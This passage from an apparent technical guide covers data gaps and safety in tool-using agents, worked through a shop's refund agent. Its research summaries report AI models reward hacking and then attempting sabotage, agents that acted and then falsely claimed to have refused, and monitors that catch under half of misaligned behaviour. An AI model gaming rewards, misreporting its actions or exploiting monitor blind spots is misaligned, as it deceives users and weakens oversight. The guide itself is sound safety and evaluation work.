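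Tests generated in this way show what an agent can do with its tools, but the goals do not come from customers. Only 12% of the tasks changed anything on a server, while every refund moves money. A task also enters the suite only if the exploring agent managed to complete it once, so requests beyond that agent's ability never appear. The shop can avoid these problems by keeping the method of grading and taking the goals from its own records:

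1. Draw whole conversations at random from the logs. Add known hazards separately, including those that the fraud filter or the telephone line keeps out of the logs.
2. Restore the order, payment and policy as they stood when each conversation began, and replace personal details.
3. Write down what the customer wants, what they know, what they will reveal only if asked, and when they would give up.
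4. Have clerks list the acceptable outcomes and the forbidden effects.
5. Run the agent on working copies of the tools, with time-outs before and after payment.
6. Ask people to play the customer in a smaller set of tasks, and compare the results with those from simulated customers.

If the shop uses some conversations to make its simulated customers more realistic, it should check those customers against different conversations. It should also compare the finished test suite with logs from a later month, rather than the logs used to create its tasks.

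## How gaps in the data lead to unsafe behaviour

An agent can often cope with a gap in its training data if the missing situation resembles familiar ones. A gap is more dangerous when the training data make a wrong action look right, or when they contain no examples of the safe action. The evidence for how this happens varies in quality, from controlled experiments to a few lines in a recall notice.

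### Shortcuts that hold throughout training

Suppose every refund in the shop's archive went to the rightful owner of the account. The rules "pay the rightful owner" and "pay whoever writes from the account" then fit the data equally well, so the agent may learn either. The difference appears only when a thief writes from a stolen account, because an agent that learned the second rule would pay the thief.

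In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, but put it in a random reachable place during testing. In the tests, the agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

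They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions an agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's run, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over mechanisms d that pursue no goal

Here η is how plausible each goal or mechanism was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. The researchers calculated these quantities for a simple grid world, but in the video games they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

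An agent that has lost its skills often stalls, but a refund agent that has kept its skills and learned the wrong rule will look up the order, check the policy and pay a fraudulent claim without showing an error message.

A program generates CoinRun's levels, so the training data looked varied, and counting the different levels would not have revealed the gap. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and randomising more improved it further. This is strong evidence that the missing situations caused the failure, because the game and the reward stayed the same.

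How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins in any position. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agents continued to rely on the cheese's location until the area was quite large.

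A change in proportions can have a similar effect. In another of their games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test levels the ratio was reversed, and the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Both objects were present throughout training, so a simple coverage check would have found nothing missing.

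These agents were small networks that learned from the pixels of video games. A refund agent built on a language model starts with much more knowledge, including some about theft, and may favour the safe rule without any examples. The 2% figure is therefore not a target for other agents. But a shop can look for the same danger in its training data by listing every feature that always accompanies a particular decision, then asking whether the feature could, in use, appear when that decision is wrong or be missing when it is right.

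### Safety training that covers only conversation

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses chat examples. But an agent's most harmful act may be a tool call. If the refund agent's safety training covered questions about how to commit refund fraud but not decisions about whether to pay a claim, the agent might refuse to explain the fraud and still pay a fraudulent claim.

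In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

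In that study, cheating led to the misbehaviour, and the safety training was too narrow to remove all of it. The results show that good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do with tools. They do not show how common the problem is in commercial agents, because the researchers deliberately set up the conditions for cheating.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different agentic datasets, some benign and some produced from prompts that asked for harmful actions. The models deteriorated by similar amounts on standard tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. A team that used only the standard tests would have judged the models about equally safe.

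The shop can check its agent by presenting each forbidden request in two ways. In one version, for example, a user asks whether the agent would refund an order to a stranger's card. In the other, the user supplies the card details and asks for the refund, and the agent has a working copy of the payment tool. If the agent refuses only in the first version, its safety training has probably not carried over to its use of tools.

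### Fine-tuning on harmless, successful tasks

To specialise a model, a company often fine-tunes it on examples of the job done well. If the examples are all harmless tasks, none of them shows the model refusing a harmful request. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of such data on web-browsing and coding agents. They measured how often each agent completed ordinary tasks, completed harmful ones and refused harmful ones.

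Fine-tuning improved the web agents. Success on ordinary tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.5% to 17.0% for GLM-4-9B and from 3.0% to 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The agents also completed far more harmful tasks. In this table, "neither" is the share left after completions and refusals:

| Harmful web tasks | Completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 23.8% | 31.7% | 44.4% |
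| Llama, after | 61.9% | 7.9% | 30.2% |
| GLM, before | 27.0% | 3.2% | 69.8% |
| GLM, after | 54.0% | 4.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, before | 14.3% | 3.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen, after | 57.1% | 12.7% | 30.2% |

The table shows two different effects, although Hahm and colleagues describe a consistent loss of safety. After fine-tuning, Llama refused harmful tasks much less often. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often, but they completed more harmful tasks because they had become more competent and failed at fewer of them. The percentages are all multiples of 1/63, which suggests that there were 63 harmful tasks and that GLM refused only one more than before.

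The results for code agents are stronger evidence that fine-tuning reduces refusals. After fine-tuning, all five models completed more harmful tasks and refused less often. The refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The fine-tuning examples begin with steps towards completing a task, so they make such openings less likely. Forcing the fine-tuned web agent to begin with "I can't" raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to 100%. The agent could therefore still refuse, although the forced opening also cut its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. On harmful code tasks, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%, so this explanation fits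 the web agent better.

These experiments show that fine-tuning on harmless tasks can make an agent more dangerous. The absence of refusals in the data may have been the cause, but Hahm and colleagues did not compare these agents with others whose fine-tuning data included refusals, so the experiments don't establish this.

The amount of training may also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. The models learned the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared, so stopping training early could prevent it. For GPT-4o, training at 0.03 times the original learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. These training examples contained deliberate faults, unlike the shop's successful refunds,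 but the result shows that the same dataset can produce models that differ greatly in safety.

The origin of generated examples may matter too. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* found that misalignment remained after the researchers removed the harmful actions from a generated dataset. When nobody had asked for harmful actions, the outcome depended on which model generated the data. The paper suggests that the tendency was spread throughout the examples, perhaps in their wording or the order of their tool calls, but does not prove either explanation. An inspector who checked each action separately could therefore miss the fault.

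### No examples of stopping or asking

Cleaning can remove examples of caution from training data. Suppose the shop exports 1,000 conversations, and in 60 of them a clerk stopped because the payment system had failed, the clerk lacked authority or the request was impossible. If the team keeps only conversations that ended in a decision about the refund, it deletes all 60. A simple model that copied the frequencies in the remaining 940 would never stop. A language model may still stop because of its earlier training, but it would not learn to do so from this dataset.

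Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether current agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

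An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts with probability a, regardless of the details, has an a(1 − a) chance of passing, which is at most 25%.

Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% on tasks where the agent should act and 59.1% on tasks where it should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. The type of problem made a large difference:

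| Reason to stop | Pairs passed, on average |
|---|---|
| Missing or failed tools | 61% |
| Disproportionate consequences | 46% |
| Missing, ambiguous or conflicting information | 40% |
| Contradictory instructions | 33% |

Tool problems were therefore among the easier reasons for models to stop, though the models varied. When a critical tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped in every pair whose ordinary version they had completed, while DeepSeek V3.2 stopped in only 31%. A shop can't assume its chosen model has learned elsewhere to stop when a critical tool fails.

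Liu and colleagues also checked what the agents did and what they told the user. On the tasks where the agent should have stopped, the outcomes were:

- The agent stopped and said so (59.9%).
- It took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask (17.8%).
- It went ahead without objecting (19.7%).
- It acted, then claimed to have refused (2.6%).

The last outcome is the rarest and arguably the worst, because it falsely reassures the user after an action that may be irreversible. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

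Better detection would not have prevented many of these failures. When the reason to stop emerged during a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. The agents were also no more careful when a task required changing something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information.

Models that were better at completing tasks were not necessarily better at stopping. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping. This pattern suggests that developers' training choices matter, but does not show which ones. Liu and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training data, so a lack of suitable examples could explain the results, but the results do not prove it. They also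 ran each task only once.

This gap is most worrying when the refund agent can move money but was trained only on completed tasks. If a payment times out, the agent has seen many examples of finishing a refund but none of waiting to check whether the money has already left.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence can increase as an input moves further from its training data. Suppose the shop builds a simple fraud check that uses only x, the number of earlier orders on the account (an invented example):

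Estimated chance that the customer is genuine = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5x − 1))

The training data contain accounts with up to ten earlier orders, and at x = 10 the estimate is 98.2%. At x = 40, which is outside the data, the formula extends the trend and gives an estimate above 99.999999%. If thieves prefer to steal old accounts because these attract less suspicion, the check will give its highest estimates for the accounts where its error is largest.

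A confidence threshold is an unreliable safeguard against unfamiliar cases. A team may have the agent pass a case to a clerk whenever its confidence is below 90%. That rule catches cases near the boundary between two familiar groups, but it misses unfamiliar cases in which the agent's confidence is high. Before relying on the rule, the team should test whether the agent's confidence drops in situations withheld from training.

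There is little official evidence that data gaps have caused unsafe behaviour in deployed agents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes a fault in the robotaxi company Zoox's driving software to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph. The danger arose when vehicles emerged from driveways at right angles to the robotaxi, especially if they crept forward and eventually stopped. The report does not establish that such vehicles were missing from the training data, so it does not show that a data gap caused the error.

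### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds:

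| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

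Investigators found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the person's earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing the road.

Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, so the problem was not simply a shortage of recorded driving. Its operators had met pedestrians crossing between junctions, and their training prepared them for it. The company therefore knew about the situation, but its software had no suitable way to represent it. Further trips would have supplied more examples without changing that design. The system may also have had too few training images of people pushing bicycles, but the investigation did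 not find this.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against inattention. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

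Uber had also set the car's original emergency braking system to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The original system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Leaving that system on as a backup might therefore have prevented the death despite the gap in Uber's software.

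Uber ran its own simulation with a version of its software from September 2018. That version detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then, the software could predict crossings away from crosswalks and kept the record of earlier positions, and Uber had changed the rules for emergency braking. The simulation tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

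### Recalls of automated vehicles

Waymo's robotaxis are a more recent case, although the cause is less certain. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the company expanded freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025. This enlarged the ODD and exposed the robotaxis to new situations.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 failures the following spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

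According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Missing training data could explain a failure to recognise the zones. Wrong priorities are a fault in how the system chooses between actions, and may persist even if it recognises every cone. The case does not establish a data gap, because the report leaves the field for the underlying cause blank and the information came from Waymo itself.

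In June, Waymo released software that improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. It also introduced better checks for planned roadworks and more help from remote staff. But in November, California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued another recall because they were still driving in closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

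Another Waymo recall shows that a system can recognise a rare condition and still behave poorly. In April 2026, an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Training on more pictures of floods might not have helped much, because the car had already detected the water. Its training data may have lacked examples of stopping for water, or its rules for choosing an action may have been wrong.

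By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says that Zoox's software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. A lack of smoke examples in the data is a plausible cause, but sensors that cannot register smoke properly would produce the same result.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software had concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. This suggests that the design change caused the fault, although a fuller test set might have revealed it before release.

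Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025, and a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the correction. The original explanation may have been incomplete, the correction may have failed, or a different fault may have produced similar behaviour.

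### Testing whether missing data caused the failure

If the refund agent pays some customers twice after a time-out, missing data are one possible cause. The agent's objective could also be wrong, for example if its training rewarded quick refunds without penalising duplicates. The underlying model might be too weak to keep track of the payment, or the shop might have let the agent make payments that a clerk would need approval to make.

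To test for a data gap, the team should add the missing data, hold everything else fixed and measure again. It needs a comparison group as well, because any extra training can change an agent. The team could train three versions from the same starting model and test each on 300 new time-out episodes (invented figures):

| Training data | Double payments | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 45 of 300 | 15% |
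| Original data and 200 more ordinary episodes | 42 of 300 | 14% |
| Original data and 200 time-out episodes | 12 of 300 | 4% |

The last two rows have the same amount of additional data, but their results differ by 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 15 points. This is good evidence that the content of the added episodes mattered. Comparing only the first and last rows would not separate the effect of that content from the effect of more training.

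The team can test the other explanations in the same way, by changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Penalise duplicate payments in training, with the same episodes | The agent makes fewer duplicate attempts |
| Weak model | Use a more capable starting model, with the same training data | The agent makes fewer duplicate attempts |
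| Excessive permissions | Make the payment tool reject a second refund | Double payments stop, even if the attempts continue |

The team should count attempted second refunds separately from completed ones. If the payment tool rejects every second refund, customers will no longer be paid twice, but the agent may still have the fault that led it to try. The shop needs to know this before it connects the agent to a tool without the same protection.

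More than one change may reduce the failures, in which case looking for a single cause makes little sense. A stronger model might need fewer examples of time-outs, and a better objective can help only if training includes episodes in which the penalty applies. The team can test the changes separately and together to see whether their effects depend on one another.

If adding 200 time-out episodes makes no difference, a data gap may still be the cause. There may be too few episodes, or they may include only time-outs that happened before the money left the shop's account, which teach the agent nothing about the dangerous case. Before ruling out a data gap, the team should check that the new episodes contain the fact that changes the correct action and an example of what the agent should do.

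Training also involves chance, so the team should repeat the comparison with several random starting points. It should also measure performance on ordinary refunds, because an agent that stops after every payment would make no double payments but would leave many customers waiting for refunds that had already gone through.

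## Closing gaps, limiting the agent and watching for change

When a team finds a gap, it can collect more data or change what the agent may do. A change in permissions often takes hours, while new data can take months. The refund agent's data contained no episodes that combined a payment time-out with a pressing customer, and the shop has five ways to treat that gap:

| Treatment | When it suits a gap | For time-outs with pressing customers |
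|---|---|---|
| Collect real episodes | The situation is common enough to record | Search clerks' records of call-backs and log new cases |
| Generate synthetic episodes | The situation is rare or dangerous, and the team knows the right action | Simulate time-outs before and after payment |
| Remove it from the agent's permitted work | Software can recognise the situation or block the action | Make the payment tool refuse a second attempt until the ledger shows whether the first went through |
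| Hand it to a person | People handle it better and have the time | Pass the conversation to a clerk |
| Accept it | The likely harm is small, and a named manager records the reasons and a review date | Only after testing |

The treatments work well together. If the situation makes up 0.8% of 5,000 episodes a week (invented figures), the shop needs seven or eight weeks to record 300 real cases, and it can block second payments in the meantime.

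### Ranking the gaps

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, calculate a model's total risk by summing p(o) · R(o) over all groups of situations. Here p(o) is a group's share, which has to come from real use, and R(o) is the model's average loss in that group. R(o) tends to be higher when a group makes up little of the training data, but the group adds less to the total if it is rare in real use. The paper sometimes uses the same symbol for both shares.

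The shop can extend this formula to allow for harm that it can undo:

Priority = number of episodes × failure rate × cost of a failure × share of the cost that is lost for good

The failure rate is unknown for a situation with no data. In this invented example, the shop assumes 15% for every gap until it has tests, and calculates the priority per 100,000 episodes:

| Gap | Episodes | Cost of a failure | Lost for good | Priority |
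|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out with a pressing customer | 800 | £60 | 75% | £5,400 |
| Refund over £500 to a closed account | 20 | £600 | 100% | £1,800 |
| Purchase split between two cards | 1,000 | £25 | 20% | £750 |
| Question about gift wrapping | 3,000 | £1 | 10% | £45 |

The time-out gap ranks first. Without the last factor, split purchases would score £3,750 and rank above closed accounts, even though the shop can correct most errors on split purchases but can't recover money from a closed account.

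Testing changes the ranking. If the agent completed 30 time-out episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the priority would fall only to £3,600. After 300 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% and the priority would be £360.

An average can make a rare but severe loss look acceptable, so the shop also needs a fixed limit. For example, it could bar the agent from any untested situation, whatever its priority, in which a single mistake could cause a permanent loss of more than £500.

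Moustafa and colleagues distinguish a data gap, where there is too little evidence to judge performance, from a confirmed performance gap, where the model clearly falls short. A data gap requires test episodes, while a performance gap requires a change to the agent, its training or its permissions. A team that doesn't distinguish the two may spend its budget on training data for something the agent already does well.

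### Collecting real cases of the right kind

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has an assistant in which a coordinating model passes merchants' requests to smaller specialised agents. One of these agents builds lists of customers who meet certain conditions, but it had no way to filter by age or gender. When a merchant asked for men aged 30 to 50, the agent searched for customer tags containing those words, and the assistant reported that there were no such customers.

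In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for real requests that the agents should have declined. Annotators labelled 1,202 requests, and the researchers used the labels to refine the instructions for four language-model judges. They then relabelled a production example as one to decline only when all four judges agreed on the reason. The final training set had 13,853 examples, including 1,086 that showed the agent declining and explaining why.

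Training on the new data raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Adding the reasons for declining to the agents' instructions, without new training, raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all of the improvement from training came where the gap was large, in the customer-list agent, which should have declined 23.8% of requests. The agent that answers questions about sales should have declined fewer than 2%, and its results hardly changed.

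A language model graded those results, but human experts reached a similar conclusion in a shadow test on 2,000 real requests. They rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. When the new agents declined a request, they were right to do so 93% of the time. But they still attempted 30% of the requests they should have declined, so training alone did not keep them within their limits.

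### Generating the missing episodes

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Moustafa and colleagues propose a loop for driving systems in which engineers generate test images for each safety requirement, find where the model performs badly, generate training images for those conditions and test again. They recommend mixing synthetic images with real ones because models trained only on synthetic images may do worse on real roads. Their paper describes a concept and reports no measurements. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), from the self-driving company Nuro, shows a synthetic driving scene generated from a written description to fill a coverage gap.

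For language-model agents, *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 34,772 usable tool-use episodes and found that only 10% contained a sound decision after a real error. It describes each episode as a path of steps, such as a failed lookup, a question to the customer, a second lookup and a cancellation. For paths with few examples, a model writes a new request and a matching starting database, and a teacher agent carries out the task with working tools. The new episode counts towards a path only if the log records those steps.

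The failed call stays in the training example as context, but the agent learns to imitate only the recovery. With one 8-billion-parameter model, adding targeted episodes had these effects:

| Test | Existing episodes | With targeted episodes |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.8% | 81.7% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 80.4% | 77.6% |

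The average rose by 3.55 points, but the third result fell. Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers also did not hold the amount of training data fixed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing the right episodes from the effect of having more. They built the episodes in the benchmarks' own environments, so it is uncertain how far the gains would carry over to a different shop.

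More repetition did not help either. When Hu and colleagues raised the target from two episodes per path to four, the average fell from 72.3% to 69.4%, again with only one run per setting. A refund team should therefore add time-out episodes in stages and test after each one.

*SENTINEL* (2026) generates training tasks from failures the agent has already made. This suits a confirmed performance gap, but it can't cover situations the agent has never met, because there are no failures to work from.

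### Checking synthetic episodes

A generator tends to omit whatever its own model handles badly. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers used less accusatory language than people and never showed real frustration. A shop that asked such a model for pressing customers might get 300 polite reminders. The matrix cell would look full, but the agent would have had no practice with the customers who cause trouble.

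Before using synthetic episodes, the shop can make four checks:

1. **Realism.** Mix the synthetic episodes with real ones and ask clerks to pick out the synthetic ones. Compare specific features too, such as how often customers repeat a demand, make an accusation or leave out the order number.
2. **Variety.** Count distinct stories instead of rewordings, and compare results across groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.
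3. **Correct action.** Confirm the outcome in the payment ledger, and check that the agent could have justified each step from what it had seen.
4. **Usefulness.** Train one version with the synthetic episodes and one without, then test both on real episodes that the generator never received.

The third check, which is easy to overlook, is whether a training step relies on information hidden from the agent. The author of a simulated time-out knows whether the money has left the account. Suppose the teacher agent also knows that the first payment failed, so it immediately pays again. The result is correct, but an agent that copies this episode will learn to retry without looking at the ledger. Hu and colleagues exclude such steps, which raised the average score by 2.75 points in their single-run comparison.

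Even a few real cases are valuable. If the shop has 20 recordings of clerks dealing with angry customers during a payment failure, it should keep some for the test and use the rest to guide the generator. Using a different model to write the test episodes reduces shared blind spots, but two models trained on similar text may still omit the same behaviour. The matrix should record real and synthetic episodes separately.

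### Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

Some limits don't need a statistical detector. Ordinary code can check whether a payment has timed out, a refund exceeds £500 or the customer has passed identity verification. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can suggest a handover, but fixed rules about its state determine whether it happens.

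Recognising when a customer is pressing the agent is harder. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a rule that calls for a handover when a user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. The shop could combine this rule with the payment status and bring in a clerk if both conditions hold. The rule can fail because software has to judge whether two messages make the same request. The block on second payments doesn't depend on that judgement and should apply after every time-out.

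The agent also needs a safe fallback, something harmless to do when it reaches a limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design in which software predicts the states a machine could soon reach and passes control to a safety controller before the machine enters a dangerous one. The refund agent should likewise stop before making a second payment. It could freeze payments on the order, tell the customer that the status is uncertain and send the clerk the full record. If no clerk works at night, the freeze has to last until morning.

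The choice between acting and handing over depends on cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least:

Threshold = 1 − cost of a handover ÷ cost of an error

In an example with invented figures, a clerk's check costs £4 and a double refund costs £45 after recoveries. The agent should therefore continue alone only if it is at least about 91% likely to be right. If it is right in 85% of time-outs with pressing customers, it should hand those cases to a clerk. If it is right in 95% of time-outs with ordinary customers, it should continue, because the expected loss of £2.25 is less than the £4 check.

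That chance should come from test results, because the agent's own confidence is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they tended to act, from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to about 91% for GPT-5-nano. Stating the cost of errors and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the researchers had also told it how accurate its predictions were likely to be.

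### How often detectors are right

Rules can't recognise every unfamiliar situation, so some teams add detectors that compare each input with the training data or look for signs of trouble inside the model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of detector on a system that finds runways in images. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were inside the ODD. Another compared simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual activity inside the model.

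The model made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The researchers give their results as shares of all images, and dividing by the numbers of wrong and correct images gives these rates:

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Model's internal activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal figures in both columns, so the first two monitors were only slightly better than chance at finding errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their gains nearly add up, but this is weak evidence, since random monitors would show much the same pattern. The ODD monitor also has another purpose, because an aircraft outside its approved conditions should not rely on the system even when the answer happens to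 be right.

The image monitor did better on some deliberately damaged images. It rejected every image with the heaviest noise, where the model was wrong 82% of the time. But with a medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the model's errors and rejected 22% of the images the model got right.

Detectors for language models also miss many failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard model, which checks another model's behaviour, caught 38.8% of misaligned behaviour when its false-alarm rate was 1%. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised the share caught to 44.8%.

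Suppose a monitor for out-of-domain requests worked equally well at the shop, and 50 of the shop's 5,000 weekly conversations were outside the ODD. The monitor would catch about 22 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be right. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision at the event rate found in deployment, and false alarms per hour of operation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that too many false alarms can teach staff to ignore the alarms.

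A detector that checks each step an agent takes has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, a harmless 12-step episode has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate can also change with the type of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one detector of hidden malicious instructions flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on an agent benchmark, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. The shop should measure false alarms on its own tool outputs before it lets a detector interrupt refunds.

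### Tracking the right shares

After release, the shop should track how often each important situation occurs and how the agent responds. For the refund agent, this means tracking the share of cases that involve each request type, a time-out, a customer who pressures the agent, a large refund or a request that fits no category. The shop should track combinations on the hazard list separately.

Outcomes need more detail than "resolved" or "unresolved". *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) distinguishes between success, partial success, failure, appropriate transfers and requests that the agent correctly called out of scope. It also flags conversations in which the agent claimed to have taken an action without a successful tool call. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) treats a high rate of declined tasks as a possible sign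 of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. A sudden fall in that rate also deserves attention, because a new version of the agent may be more willing to guess.

One alarm threshold can come from chance variation. For a situation with a usual share p in n episodes, a common upper limit is:

Alarm count = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

The shop handles 5,000 episodes a week, and time-outs with pressing customers usually make up 0.8% of them. It therefore expects 40 a week and raises an alarm at 59. A doubling of the share would almost certainly trigger an alarm within a week. A rise to 1% would have only about an 11% chance of triggering one each week, so the shop would wait about nine weeks on average. It can find small changes sooner by also checking monthly totals. If it tracked 30 shares this way, with an upper and a lower limit for each, it should expect roughly four false alarms a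 year.

Another threshold should be based on the decision that relies on the share. Suppose a manager accepted the split-purchase gap when its priority was £750 and set a maximum of £1,500. If split purchases rise from 1% of episodes to 2%, the priority reaches that maximum and the acceptance expires, even if the rise is too gradual to set off the other alarm.

### Events that call for a new assessment

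Some changes call for new tests before any share moves:

| Event | What may change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The possible actions and their harm | Add cells to the matrix and test the tool's failures |
| New group of users | The mix and wording of requests | Sample their conversations and review the ODD |
| New model version | Behaviour in every cell | Repeat the hazard tests and reset the handover thresholds |
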